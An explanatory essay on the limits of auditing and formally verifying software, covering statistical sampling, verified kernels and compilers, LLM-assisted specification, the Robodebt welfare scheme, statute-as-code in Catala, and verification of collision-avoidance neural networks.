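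A second result resembles the 3/n rule. When m × ε is well below 1, the sample will probably contain no errors, and Wang proves that no method can then detect miscalibration as large as the error rate itself. A third result shows that neither the system nor another model can do the check without knowing the right answers. Two situations can produce identical outputs and differ only in which answers are true, so anyone who sees only the outputs cannot tell a well-calibrated system from a badly calibrated one.

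The theorems assume that the calibration gap changes smoothly and, for the main lower bound, that the confidence scores cluster near the system's accuracy. The proven upper and lower bounds also differ by a logarithmic factor. Since the bounds describe the worst case, a particular system may be easier to audit. The experiments are less careful than the mathematics. Wang tested whether language models' confidence tracks their calibration error, and reports no significant relationship in 80% of 27 comparisons in one part of the paper and in 89% of 14 in another, although no whole number out of 14 rounds to 89%.

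Calibration is also harder to measure than accuracy. Wang estimates that on a test of about 14,000 exam questions, the smallest detectable difference in calibration is 4.7 times the smallest detectable difference in accuracy. An auditor who only wants to count wrongful refusals does not need to measure calibration and can use the 3/n rule.

### Getting by with fewer cases

Auditors can reduce these numbers by choosing cases deliberately. If the office records who belongs to the 1% group, auditors can use stratified sampling to draw 30,000 of its members directly and ignore the other 2.97 million cases. They can also leave out cases that cannot contain the error, such as approvals when looking for wrongful refusals. If the program refuses a fifth of applicants, one wrongful refusal per 10,000 applicants equals one per 2,000 refusals, so 6,000 refused cases are enough. Neither method helps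 if the office doesn't record group membership or if the group has too few members.

In active sampling, auditors use early results to decide which cases to examine next. For calibration, Wang finds that choosing which confidence levels to test removes L from the bound and replaces the cube root with a square root. One example in the preprint is a medical-imaging system with ten demographic groups, the smallest of which makes up 5% of patients. By the preprint's formulas, passive sampling needs 1.25 million labels, more than the roughly 700,000 available, while active sampling needs about 25,000. Wang notes that the infrastructure for such audits does not yet exist.

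Error rates far above those of flight controls are also acceptable for many decisions. An employer might accept a screening program that wrongly rejects one applicant in 100, an error rate that 300 test cases can support. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately reliable robot could reduce the risk. A benefits office can compare its program with the caseworkers it replaces. But at one error in 100, a program that handles a million applicants could wrongly refuse 10,000 of them, so the office still needs a way to find and correct these errors. If caseworkers regularly re-examine a random sample of recent decisions, they also keep the estimated error rate up to date.

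Evidence from outside the tests, such as the developers' record on earlier projects, can also help, but Littlewood and Strigini show that its value is usually limited. If a team has met its reliability target in all ten of its previous projects, and nothing else is known, the probability that it will do so again is 11/12. Expert judgement has a similar weakness. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) looks for cautious ways to use it. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a program fails on at most one case in 10,000. If the expert is wrong, the program might always fail, so the expert's opinion guarantees only that the probability of failure on the next case is at most about 1%.

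Some kinds of evidence suggest that a program has no faults, rather than that it rarely fails. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini place the usual work of removing bugs and proving their absence in this category. They regret that nobody systematically collects data on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

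## Formally verified programs in which bugs were found

Two groups of researchers, publishing in 2011 and 2017, looked for errors in four programs with machine-checked proofs. They found errors in all four, but hardly any in the parts that the proofs covered.

### A proof of a whole kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can disrupt every program on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented a kernel of the same name and a machine-checked proof that its code always follows its specification. They believed it was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel.

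The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification describes what the kernel does when a program makes a request, but not how. A more detailed specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The third is the code itself, 8,700 lines in the programming language C. The team proved that every step the C code can take matches a step in the detailed specification, and that every step there matches one in the abstract specification. The C code therefore never does anything that the abstract specification rules out. Anyone proving a further fact about the kernel can often use the abstract specification alone, which is a third as long as the code when both are written in the same notation.

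The team also proved that the kernel never crashes, never gets stuck in an infinite loop, and correctly checks input from other programs, even malicious ones. Heartbleed was caused by a failure to check input, specifically its length.

Writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Of the time spent on the proof, 11 person-years went into seL4 itself and 9 into tools and libraries that later projects can reuse. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of C. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, estimates that it would fill about 3,500 printed pages. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel of the same kind to need only about 6 person-years of proof work.

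Before the team began to verify the C code in earnest, students had used the kernel in several projects and engineers had started adapting it to another type of processor. This work exposed 16 defects, and the proof exposed another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification. For example, one hardware component returns 0xFF (255) to signal that no device needs attention, but in one place the code checked for zero instead. Although the causes were simple, many of these defects could have crashed the kernel or created a security vulnerability.

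In their proof of seL4, Klein and colleagues assumed that the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. They also assumed that the compiler correctly translated the C code into machine instructions.

### Random tests of eleven compilers

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that finds compiler bugs by generating random C programs. Csmith avoids the 191 kinds of operation whose result the C standard leaves undefined, so that each program has only one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong, usually one whose result differed from the majority's.

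"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to more than 325 bug reports to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 for GCC and 202 for LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler tested silently produced wrong code from some valid programs. One version of GCC translated a comparison of 1 with 255 so that 1 came out larger.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, separately written programs often failed on the same inputs, which is a reason to be wary of majority votes. Yang and colleagues looked for this problem but never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong result. They suspect that compilers differ so much in how they represent programs internally that their errors rarely coincide.

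One of the 11 compilers, CompCert, came with a proof. Its main theorem is that if CompCert accepts a program and produces a translation, the translation behaves as the C standard allows the original to behave. As Leroy explains in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, safety properties proved for the source code then also hold for the compiled program. According to Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* (2011), the work took four person-years and 50,000 lines in the proof language Coq.

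Csmith initially found six bugs that made CompCert produce wrong code. All six were in the front end, which reads the C source and which the proof didn't cover. In one case, a program checked whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1. The result should always be true, but the compiled program gave false. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end.

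Two further bugs came from the proof's mathematical description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has only 16 bits for a number, but the description omitted this limit, so CompCert could generate numbers that didn't fit. The next tool in the chain caught the error. Yang and colleagues then spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert's development version and found no more cases where it generated wrong code. As of early 2011, it was the only compiler they had tested in which they could no longer find such errors.

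Csmith's programs contained no text strings, recursion or arithmetic with fractions, so the result does not extend to those features. But within hours, the same method had found errors in each commercial compiler that made it generate wrong code. CompCert's record is therefore probably due in large part to its proof.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

The second group, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, looked at distributed systems, in which several computers keep copies of the same data so that a service can continue when one fails. These systems are hard to program because messages can arrive late, twice or not at all. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar.

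They read the code, specifications and documentation, looking for assumptions that might be false. They also wrote a tool that duplicated and reordered messages, interrupted disk writes and produced false error reports, as real networks and operating systems sometimes do. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They reported their findings to the developers.

They found 16 bugs. Two were in specifications, three in the verification tools and 11 in what they call the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proved part of a system to the network, the disk and its users. Nine of those 11 could make a server crash or hang. Others corrupted data. For example, if a restarting Verdi server failed to open the copy of its data that it regularly saved to disk, even if the only reason was that too many other files were open, it carried on as if the file did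 not exist. It could then return results as though none of the earlier operations had happened.

The most alarming bug was in IronFleet's verification tools. A program called NuBuild sent each file of source code to a verifier called Dafny, which relied on a third program, Z3, to find the proofs. The failure went as follows:

1. The IronFleet package combined a 64-bit version of Z3 with 32-bit libraries, so Z3 crashed as soon as it started.
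2. Dafny then printed two messages. The first gave the number of errors Z3 had found in the code, which was zero because Z3 had checked nothing. The second reported that Z3 had crashed.
3. NuBuild read the first message and stopped.
4. NuBuild reported that the code had passed and built the finished program.

Any program would have passed this way, even one that made a plainly false claim. The developer would have seen no warning, and the process took about as long as usual. The same failure could also have happened occasionally on a correctly installed system, for example if Z3 ran out of memory. The fix changed the order in which NuBuild looked for the messages.

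In more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in how the three verified systems carried out their protocols, the intricate rules by which the computers agree on the data. They counted 12 such errors in one year of bug reports for four unverified systems. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users, but the proofs should have helped most with the protocols. Their explanation is that an error in verified code can survive only if a mistake in the specification or the tools hides it. The two mistakes have to match, which is unlikely if they arise independently.

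### The trusted base, layer by layer

The trusted base is everything that has to be right for a proof to hold in practice. If the benefits office commissioned a machine-checked proof of its three-line heating allowance program, the proof's trusted base would have five layers.

The first is the specification, which in IronFleet's case did not require the system to carry out each request only once, even though a computer that receives no reply will usually send its request again. IronFleet's code did recognise such duplicates, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled that feature by changing seven lines, the altered code still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not regard it as a bug, and they added a comment to the code noting it. A benefits program with the same omission could pay an applicant twice after a clerk resubmitted a form,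 and a proof that every eligible applicant receives $100 would still be valid.

Fonseca and colleagues suggest finding such omissions by deliberately breaking the program and checking whether the proof still succeeds. If someone changes "≤" to "<" in the allowance program and it still passes the checker, the specification doesn't cover applicants whose income is exactly at the limit.

The proof tools are the second layer. A simple precaution is to occasionally give them a false claim and check that they reject it, which would have exposed NuBuild's error. The compiler is the third layer. The office could use CompCert instead of an ordinary compiler, but it would then rely on CompCert's specification and proof tools.

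The fourth layer is the hardware. The processor has to work, and the proof's description of it has to be accurate, which CompCert's was not. The last layer is the environment, which consists of the operating system, the network, stored files, other programs and the people who use them. For the office, this includes the database that supplies each applicant's income.

An operating system can have millions of lines of code, but Fonseca and colleagues found their bugs mostly in a few hundred lines at the boundary between verified and unverified code. They concentrated their search there and may have missed errors elsewhere. The boundary is still a sensible place for an auditor to start, since the tests they designed to check it, along with the specifications and verification tools, can detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

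### Two old objections to program proofs

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that proofs about programs could not earn the trust that mathematicians place in theorems. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, discuss it, look for mistakes and use the result in their own work. The three thought proofs about programs were too long and tedious for anyone to give them that kind of attention.

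The seL4 proof supports the premise, since few people will ever read its 3,500 pages. Defenders of verification reply that nobody needs to, because software checks every step. Klein and colleagues point out that their tool can also export a proof that a small, simple checker can examine independently. People still have to read the specification and trust the checker, but both are far shorter than the proof.

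CompCert's test results are another reply. *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), a post on Lipton's own blog, quoted Yang and colleagues' findings about CompCert under a heading that described formal methods as a "bugscreen".

The objection still applies to everything the checker cannot check. Outsiders discovered NuBuild's false reports because they spent months reading and testing other people's work. Whether IronFleet's specification was complete depended on what its users expected, which the two groups could settle only by discussing it. A specification that nobody outside the project has read has not had the scrutiny that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis considered essential.

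In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection. He argued that a proof can be conclusive about a program as an abstract object, but not about what happens when a physical machine runs it, because that is a question of cause and effect.

Defenders mostly accept the distinction but deny that it makes verification pointless. Klein and colleagues write that "verification can never be absolute". Abramson and Pike (2011), in *When Formal Systems Kill*, claim only that a verified program is certain to meet its specification if assumptions about its environment hold, such as that nothing physically destroys the computer. Some of these assumptions are probabilistic. For example, engineers design an aircraft's computers to withstand a certain number of simultaneous faults, so a proof that they will work is only as reliable as the estimate that faults will not exceed that number.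 Abramson and Pike admit that people who debate verification sometimes gloss over this.

Engineers who calculate the load on a wing also rely on assumptions about the physical world, but they can build the wing to carry one and a half times the expected load. Abramson and Pike note that software has no equivalent safety margin. They cite De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's observation that changing a single 1 to a 0 can reverse what a program does, and imagine an American aircraft carrier that turns into a Soviet submarine because one bolt is missing. Similarly, one false assumption in the trusted base can void a proof, as happened when Z3 crashed.

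Fetzer was therefore right about what a proof can establish, but his argument is a reason to combine proofs with tests, not to give up on proofs. A test runs the compiled program on a real machine, so it can reveal errors in layers that the proof assumes are correct.

### When a language model writes the code and the check

Cost has probably deterred more organisations from formal verification than either objection. Developers seldom verify everyday software because writing and maintaining a formal model has cost more than it was worth, according to *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026). Language models are starting to change this by doing much of the writing. It is unclear how much they would save on a proof as large as seL4's, but they have made weaker kinds of formal checking affordable even for a restaurant.

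The restaurant is Dubray's own, in Kirkland, Washington. Anthropic's Claude models wrote its payment software, which has to keep the cash register, the card terminal and the payment company Finix in agreement. Claude models also built a 530-line formal model of the software, audited it and wrote a patch for the faults they found. In under a second, a program called a model checker explored every state the formal model could reach, at most 103 in any version before the patch. This proves facts about the model but not about the code.

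The model's main safety rules held when messages went missing or customers paid just as staff cancelled. They failed when Dubray added rarer problems one at a time, and the audit found seven gaps. In the most serious one, an employee cancels a payment before the request to create it has reached Finix, so the terminal has nothing to cancel yet. The request then arrives, the customer taps a card, and Finix takes the money for an order that the register lists as cancelled.

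Dubray reproduced this and two other gaps by running the real code against an emulator, a program that imitates Finix's service. He then sent a few requests to Finix's own test service and found an error that the audit could not have found. When the register sends the same payment request twice, Finix rejects the second and returns the reference number of the original payment. The register's code looked for this number in a particular field, where the emulator always put it. The actual service puts it in a link and in the text of the error message, so the code's main procedure for recovering from duplicate requests could never run.

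The damage was limited because a fallback procedure would still have kept a record of the payment, but a successful payment could have stayed unconfirmed for longer. Dubray tested only one version of Finix's interface, without a physical card. He was also examining his own system, although the finding counts against it.

The audit missed the error because the code, the emulator and the formal model all contained the same misreading of Finix's replies. Dubray calls the emulator a correlated oracle, meaning one that shares the program's mistakes. Shared mistakes undermine the protection that Fonseca and colleagues saw in verification. An error in verified code stays hidden only if the standard for judging the code contains a matching mistake, but that is much more likely when the same author, or the same family of language models, writes both.

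A specification that a model derives from existing code has the same weakness. Dubray gave seven language models the payment software's source code, asked them to write specifications, and compared the results with 101 recorded steps of the software's behaviour. In the simplest format, specifications from the two strongest Claude models matched every step in all five attempts. But the recordings came from the software running with the emulator, so a perfect score meant the specification agreed with the code, including its mistakes.

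So even if machines wrote the proofs, people would still have to decide what the program should do. Klein and colleagues needed about four person-months to write seL4's abstract specification, a small part of the project, and automating the whole proof would not remove that work. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* that formal verification can help check the answers of advanced AI systems, but somebody still has to make sure that what goes into the verifier is well specified. Proving a design correct doesn't remove the problem either. Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* looks at software based on Raft, the protocol used in Verdi, and concludes that the code will only be as solid as the assumptions of the people or language models who write it.

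Some requirements are known only to the people who run an organisation. An early version of Dubray's patch automatically refunded certain faulty payments. The register cannot limit refunds to particular employees, so this version would have let any employee issue one. The patch changed only after the owner pointed this out, and Dubray concedes that his formal methods could not have found the problem.

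Dubray could check his assumptions about Finix by sending it a request. An office that automates a benefit has no similar way to test its reading of the law. It can ask lawyers and caseworkers who have not seen the code to work out sample cases from the statute, but someone has to request that check and act on the result. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the software carried out an unlawful rule.

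## Robodebt: software that carried out an unlawful rule

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran an automated scheme, commonly known as Robodebt, to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits and make them repay the money. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, concluded that the scheme's method of assessing income was inaccurate and did not comply with the Social Security Act. The false debts resulted from the rule itself, so they would have arisen even if the software had applied it without error.

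### Twenty-six equal fortnights

Australians on income support reported their earnings every fortnight, and the law tied each fortnight's benefit to that fortnight's income. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, could also get people's yearly earnings from the tax office. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the scheme spread the yearly figure evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher than the reported earnings for a fortnight, the department inferred under-reporting and invited the person to disprove it. If they did not, the department demanded that they repay the supposed overpayment.

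Suppose someone earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses the job, and spends the other 13 on benefit with no earnings. (All sums in this section are in Australian dollars.) The real benefit formula has more steps, so this example uses a simplified taper: the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. The person truthfully reports no income while on benefit and receives 13 × $600, or $7,800. The scheme would then calculate:

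```
yearly income:             13 × $2,000 = $26,000
average per fortnight:     $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000
reduction per fortnight:   0.5 × ($1,000 − $200) = $400
benefit due per fortnight: $600 − $400 = $200
debt:                      13 × ($600 − $200) = $5,200
```

The person owes nothing, but the government demands two-thirds of the benefit back.

Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, explained in The Conversation that such steady earnings are unlikely for the many recipients who don't work standard full-time hours. They are especially unlikely for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Before Robodebt, officials seldom averaged incomes, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the earnings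 were regular.

### What a proof would have shown

Even a proof of the department's averaging code as thorough as the one for the seL4 kernel would not have exposed the error if the specification was the department's own rule. The code followed that rule, so the proof would have been valid and $5,200 would have been the correct output. A tester who used the same rule as the oracle would also have expected $5,200. The error was that the rule conflicted with the Act, which is the kind of problem validation is meant to find.

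The law required that nobody owe money for a fortnight unless the benefit paid was more than the amount due on that fortnight's actual earnings. No program could have guaranteed this invariant from the data the scheme used. A second person might earn $1,000 in every fortnight of the year, receive benefit in 13 of them, and falsely report no income for those 13. This person was overpaid $5,200, but the data again show a yearly total of $26,000 and 13 reports of zero. Any program that reads only these figures must treat the two people alike, so it will be wrong about at least one of them. Distinguishing them requires more evidence, such as payslips.

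The scheme left recipients to supply that evidence and raised a debt if they did not, which was a second flaw in the rule. People can fail to answer a letter because they have moved house or are ill, and the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some needed payslips from jobs they had left years earlier. A proof would have confirmed that the software raised a debt whenever the evidence failed to arrive, as specified.

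### Warnings and legal advice

A test in 2014 revealed the problem before the scheme began, but the Department of Human Services went ahead anyway. The department had compared debts based on averaging with debts that staff calculated by hand. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the Royal Commission's findings, just over 95% of the averaged debts differed from the manual ones. The summary does not give the size of the differences. The test revealed the problem because its oracle was the manual calculation instead of the averaging rule.

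It also had legal warnings. In June 2014 its compliance staff wrote that legislation was no barrier, because section 1068-G8 of the Social Security Act allowed averaging. The Royal Commission called this a complete misunderstanding, because the section permits a form of averaging only in specified circumstances. Later that year a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the law. In January 2015 a colleague of hers strongly advised against the proposal.

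Human Services responded by removing the references to averaging from the brief to the minister. The version that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 included a promise of "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated", and the committee approved it.

By the end of 2016 the scheme was drawing heavy public criticism, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, opened an inquiry. In 2017 Social Services obtained new legal advice that defended averaging. The Royal Commission found that this advice was wrong and that its author wrote it under pressure. Officials gave the Ombudsman a false account of why the 2014 advice no longer applied. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was lawful, and it continued.

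The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) later investigated six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. In March 2026 it found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled Social Services staff who were preparing the Cabinet submission, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The NACC cleared the other four people of corrupt conduct. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution because key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal court.

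Other outside checks also did little to stop the scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging in many first-tier decisions while the scheme was running. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, but the department kept applying the rule to everyone else. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that aspects of the process were unlawful, and in November the government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income.

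The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which concern how an unlawful rule reached the programmers. It recommended that proposals to Cabinet state whether they need new legislation and include any legal advice on that question, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-tier decisions. It also asked the government to consider a legal framework under which agencies would make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and to consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions.

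Publishing the rule would probably have been the cheapest of these protections. Whiteford told the ANU Reporter that he warned about the averaging in 2017 and thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that". He recognised the mistake without examining any code. An auditor with full access to the software but no knowledge of welfare law could easily have missed it. But publication has limits, because critics had publicly identified the problem by early 2017 and the government defended the scheme for almost three more years.

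### The people and the money

Estimates of the number of victims vary, partly because they cover different groups. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. Mortgage Business puts the unlawful debts at $1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people. The government collected only part of this, taking over $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’* (2023). Some borrowed or drew on their retirement savings to pay. The Royal Commission linked at least three suicides to the scheme.

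Victims brought a class action in 2019, and the government settled it in 2020. According to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*, the settlement covered more than $720 million in wrongly claimed debts, $400 million in unlawful demands, and $112 million in compensation for 400,000 people. The compensation averaged $280 per person. The Royal Commission then found new evidence of what officials had known, and the victims' lawyers reopened the case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million.

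A Federal Court judge approved this second settlement on 23 June 2026. *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (SBS News, 2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the $475 million, an average of $3,800 each. With costs, the settlement could reach $548.5 million, bringing the scheme's total cost to the government to more than $2.4 billion. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that the company that financed the lawsuit appealed over its own payout in August 2026.

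The evidence that led to higher compensation came mostly from emails, briefs and drafts, not from the software. A complete log would have shown how the program calculated each debt, but not that officials had received advice against the method.

### Why statutes resist specification

Robodebt's rule was clearly unlawful, and lawyers told the department so. But even an honest and careful agency would find it hard to turn a benefits statute into a software specification.

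Many statutes use open terms. Legal scholars distinguish rules, whose content is fixed in advance, from standards, whose content is decided only when somebody judges a case. *Not Self-Decidable*, a 2026 study of language models, gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" requires judgement. The economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so a standard can be the better choice when cases are rare and varied.

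Statutes also grant discretion. Under the Social Security Act, officials may waive a debt in "special circumstances" if certain other conditions are met. A programmer can turn this into a list of circumstances, such as serious illness or domestic violence, but the program will then refuse a waiver to anyone whose special circumstances are not on the list. Replacing the power to consider each case with a fixed rule may also be unlawful.

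Exceptions may appear many pages away from the rules they modify, or in another statute. Section 1068-G8 was such an exception, and the compliance staff read its narrow permission as a general one.

The last difficulty is that a statute can refer to facts that aren't in a program's data. The law on fortnightly income was precise enough to program, but the department didn't have the fortnightly figures, so it substituted a yearly figure that was easy to get. An auditor can look for such substitutions by checking which data field is supposed to represent each fact that the statute mentions.

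### Writing the law as code

The best reply to this pessimism is that much of tax and benefit law is arithmetic, which lawyers and programmers can translate into code together. In 2021 the computer scientists Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko presented Catala, a programming language designed for statutes. A Catala program reproduces the text of the law, with the code for each passage directly below it. A lawyer can therefore compare the two passage by passage without understanding the whole program.

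Catala also follows the way legislators write. The programmer states a general rule, adds each exception at the point where the law introduces it, and declares which rule it overrides. Suppose one amendment to the heating allowance gives pensioners $150 instead of $100, and another gives $120 to any household with a baby. Neither mentions the other. In an ordinary program, a pensioner raising a baby grandchild might get whichever amount the programmer checked first, and nobody would notice that the law is unclear. Catala stops with an error because two exceptions apply and neither has priority, so the programmer has to ask a lawyer.

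When Merigoux and his colleagues used the method to translate the rules for French family benefits, they found a bug in the official implementation. Date calculations are another source of error, because software libraries differ on whether one month after 31 January is 28 February or 1 March. In 2024 Merigoux, Raphaël Monat and Aymeric Fromherz built a tool that detects calculations whose result depends on such a choice. It found several in their Catala version of the French housing benefit rules, but it can't determine which date the law requires.

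The French tax authority writes its income tax calculation in its own programming language, which dates from 1990. Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko built a new compiler for that language and validated it against the authority's private test cases. Passing those tests is good evidence that the compiler reproduces the authority's calculation, but it doesn't show that the authority has interpreted the tax code correctly, because the authority also supplied the expected answers.

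A Catala program treats open terms and discretion as inputs. For example, "special circumstances" can become a yes-or-no field that a caseworker fills in. This division of labour is sensible as long as the caseworker has time to consider the question and doesn't accept the default without thinking.

Catala would have made the misreading behind Robodebt easier to find. Anyone translating section 1068-G8 would have had to write down the conditions under which it allows averaging, and a lawyer comparing the code with the text could have seen that most recipients didn't meet them. The program would also have needed fortnightly earnings as an input, which would have exposed the missing data. But this would have helped only if the people in charge wanted to find the error. The department already knew from its own comparison that averaging was inaccurate, and it had received legal advice that the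 method was probably unlawful.

### Can language models sort the rules?

Before writing a statute as code, somebody has to decide which of its conditions a program can check and which need judgement. A large body of law contains thousands of conditions, so people may want a language model to sort them. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested whether models can do this.

The study used 832 conditions. Of these, 175 came from the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, and 56 from guidance by FINRA, which oversees American brokers. Another 73 were rules for an AI agent that a company uses in its credit business. The rest were synthetic examples and clear cases for comparison. Four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B) classified each condition as "decidable", meaning that a fixed procedure could settle it from stated facts without interpretation,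 or as requiring judgement.

The models agreed almost perfectly on the clear cases. Rhodes measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Pairs of models scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on the clear cases, but only between 0.20 and 0.50 on the two regulatory texts. At least one model differed from the others on 65% of the AI Act's conditions and 52% of FINRA's.

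No model was consistently the cautious one, as a comparison of GPT-4o and Llama shows:

| | AI Act and FINRA (231 conditions) | Credit agent's rules (73 conditions) |
|---|---|---|
| **Called decidable by GPT-4o** | 41 | 62 |
| **Called decidable by Llama** | 145 | 48 |
| **Judgement conditions GPT-4o called decidable** | 1% | 71% |
| **Judgement conditions Llama called decidable** | 37% | 46% |

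If a model sends a simple date comparison to a human or AI judge, the agency only wastes some money, but if it classifies a judgement as decidable, a program will certify compliance that nobody has assessed, and the result will look like any other. All four models leaned towards the second mistake on the credit agent's rules. Rhodes suggests they did so because the rules name data fields. One rule forbids the agent to set a field called "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. A program can easily read the field, but the agent fills it in, so the check would only show what the agent recorded.

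Accepting only the conditions that all four models called decidable worked fairly well on the regulatory texts. For the AI Act, this left 24 of the 175 conditions, and the models were right about 23 of them according to the study's reference labels. But the 24 included only about a fifth of the decidable conditions. On the credit agent's rules, where the models made the same mistakes, they were wrong about 7 of the 41 conditions they agreed on.

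More detailed instructions made the models agree more often but did not make them reliable. Given a step-by-step procedure and worked examples, the models all gave the same answer on 71 regulatory conditions where their answers had previously differed. Those answers were right for 58% of the conditions, whereas always answering "decidable" would have been right for 75%.

Rhodes also tried having a model write the check for each condition, then testing whether the check used trustworthy data and gave stable results when the record was reworded. On the credit agent's rules, this procedure accepted 20 conditions, 3 of them wrongly. Its error rate was 15%, compared with 17% for unanimity, but it accepted only half as many conditions.

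The evidence has several weaknesses. A language model also assigned the reference labels for the regulatory texts, so the accuracy figures depend on those labels, although the disagreement figures do not. Rhodes repeated part of the study with one human annotator's labels for 53 FINRA rules. The models again disagreed with one another, but this time all leaned towards caution. Because there was only one annotator, the study can't show whether lawyers would agree with each other more than the models did. Only 24 of the credit agent's rules needed judgement, so the percentages for those rules are imprecise. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 date from 2024, and the only reasoning model in the study was small, so current systems may do better.

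Even so, the results are a good reason to review a model's classifications before relying on them. An agency could still use several models to propose which conditions to automate, and have a lawyer examine each proposal and the data field it relies on. The lawyer would at least have a written rule to compare with the law. A machine-learning system may have no such rule, and it can meet the objective its developers gave it in ways they never intended.

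## Collision-avoidance networks and the verification of learned models

Developers set up a neural network as a structure of simple arithmetic steps, and a training program adjusts the numbers in it, called weights, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes the rule that the network follows, and an auditor can read every weight and still not know what that rule is.

Often nobody can write down the right outputs either. A caseworker can work out any applicant's heating allowance from the written rule, but no rule defines which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. The review article *Trustworthy AI* adds that developers expect a learned model to work only on data similar to what it will process in use. A proof about the model therefore needs assumptions about data that nobody has seen yet. The review asks how anyone could trust these assumptions, since they may be the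 same ones the developers relied on to build the model.

### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, was a favourable case for verification because its developers had already computed a table that maps sensor readings to advice. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, and the developers worried about fitting it into certified aircraft hardware. An experimental version replaced it with 45 small neural networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes.

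The table covers a finite set of situations, while the networks also produce advice for the situations in between. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the 3/n rule for rare failures, even if that many random encounters produced no failures, the result would only support an upper limit of two failures per million encounters.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) aims to prove facts about how drone collision-avoidance networks behave on every input in a given range. Each network takes five inputs: the distance ρ to the other aircraft, the direction θ to it, its heading ψ relative to the drone's, and the two aircraft's speeds. The network scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", and weak and strong turns to the left and right. It selects the advisory with the lowest score.

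One property says that if another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the network never advises "clear of conflict":

```
for every input with
    1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800            (feet)
    −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06           (radians; 0 is straight ahead)
    ψ ≥ 3.10                   (radians; π is the opposite heading)
    v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960   (feet per second)

score(clear of conflict) > lowest score among the other four
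```

Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks it applied to, in about eight hours total. But the property is modest. At these speeds the aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they are less than a second from meeting, and the strongest turn is only three degrees per second. The proof doesn't show that the network gives a warning in time or picks the right direction.

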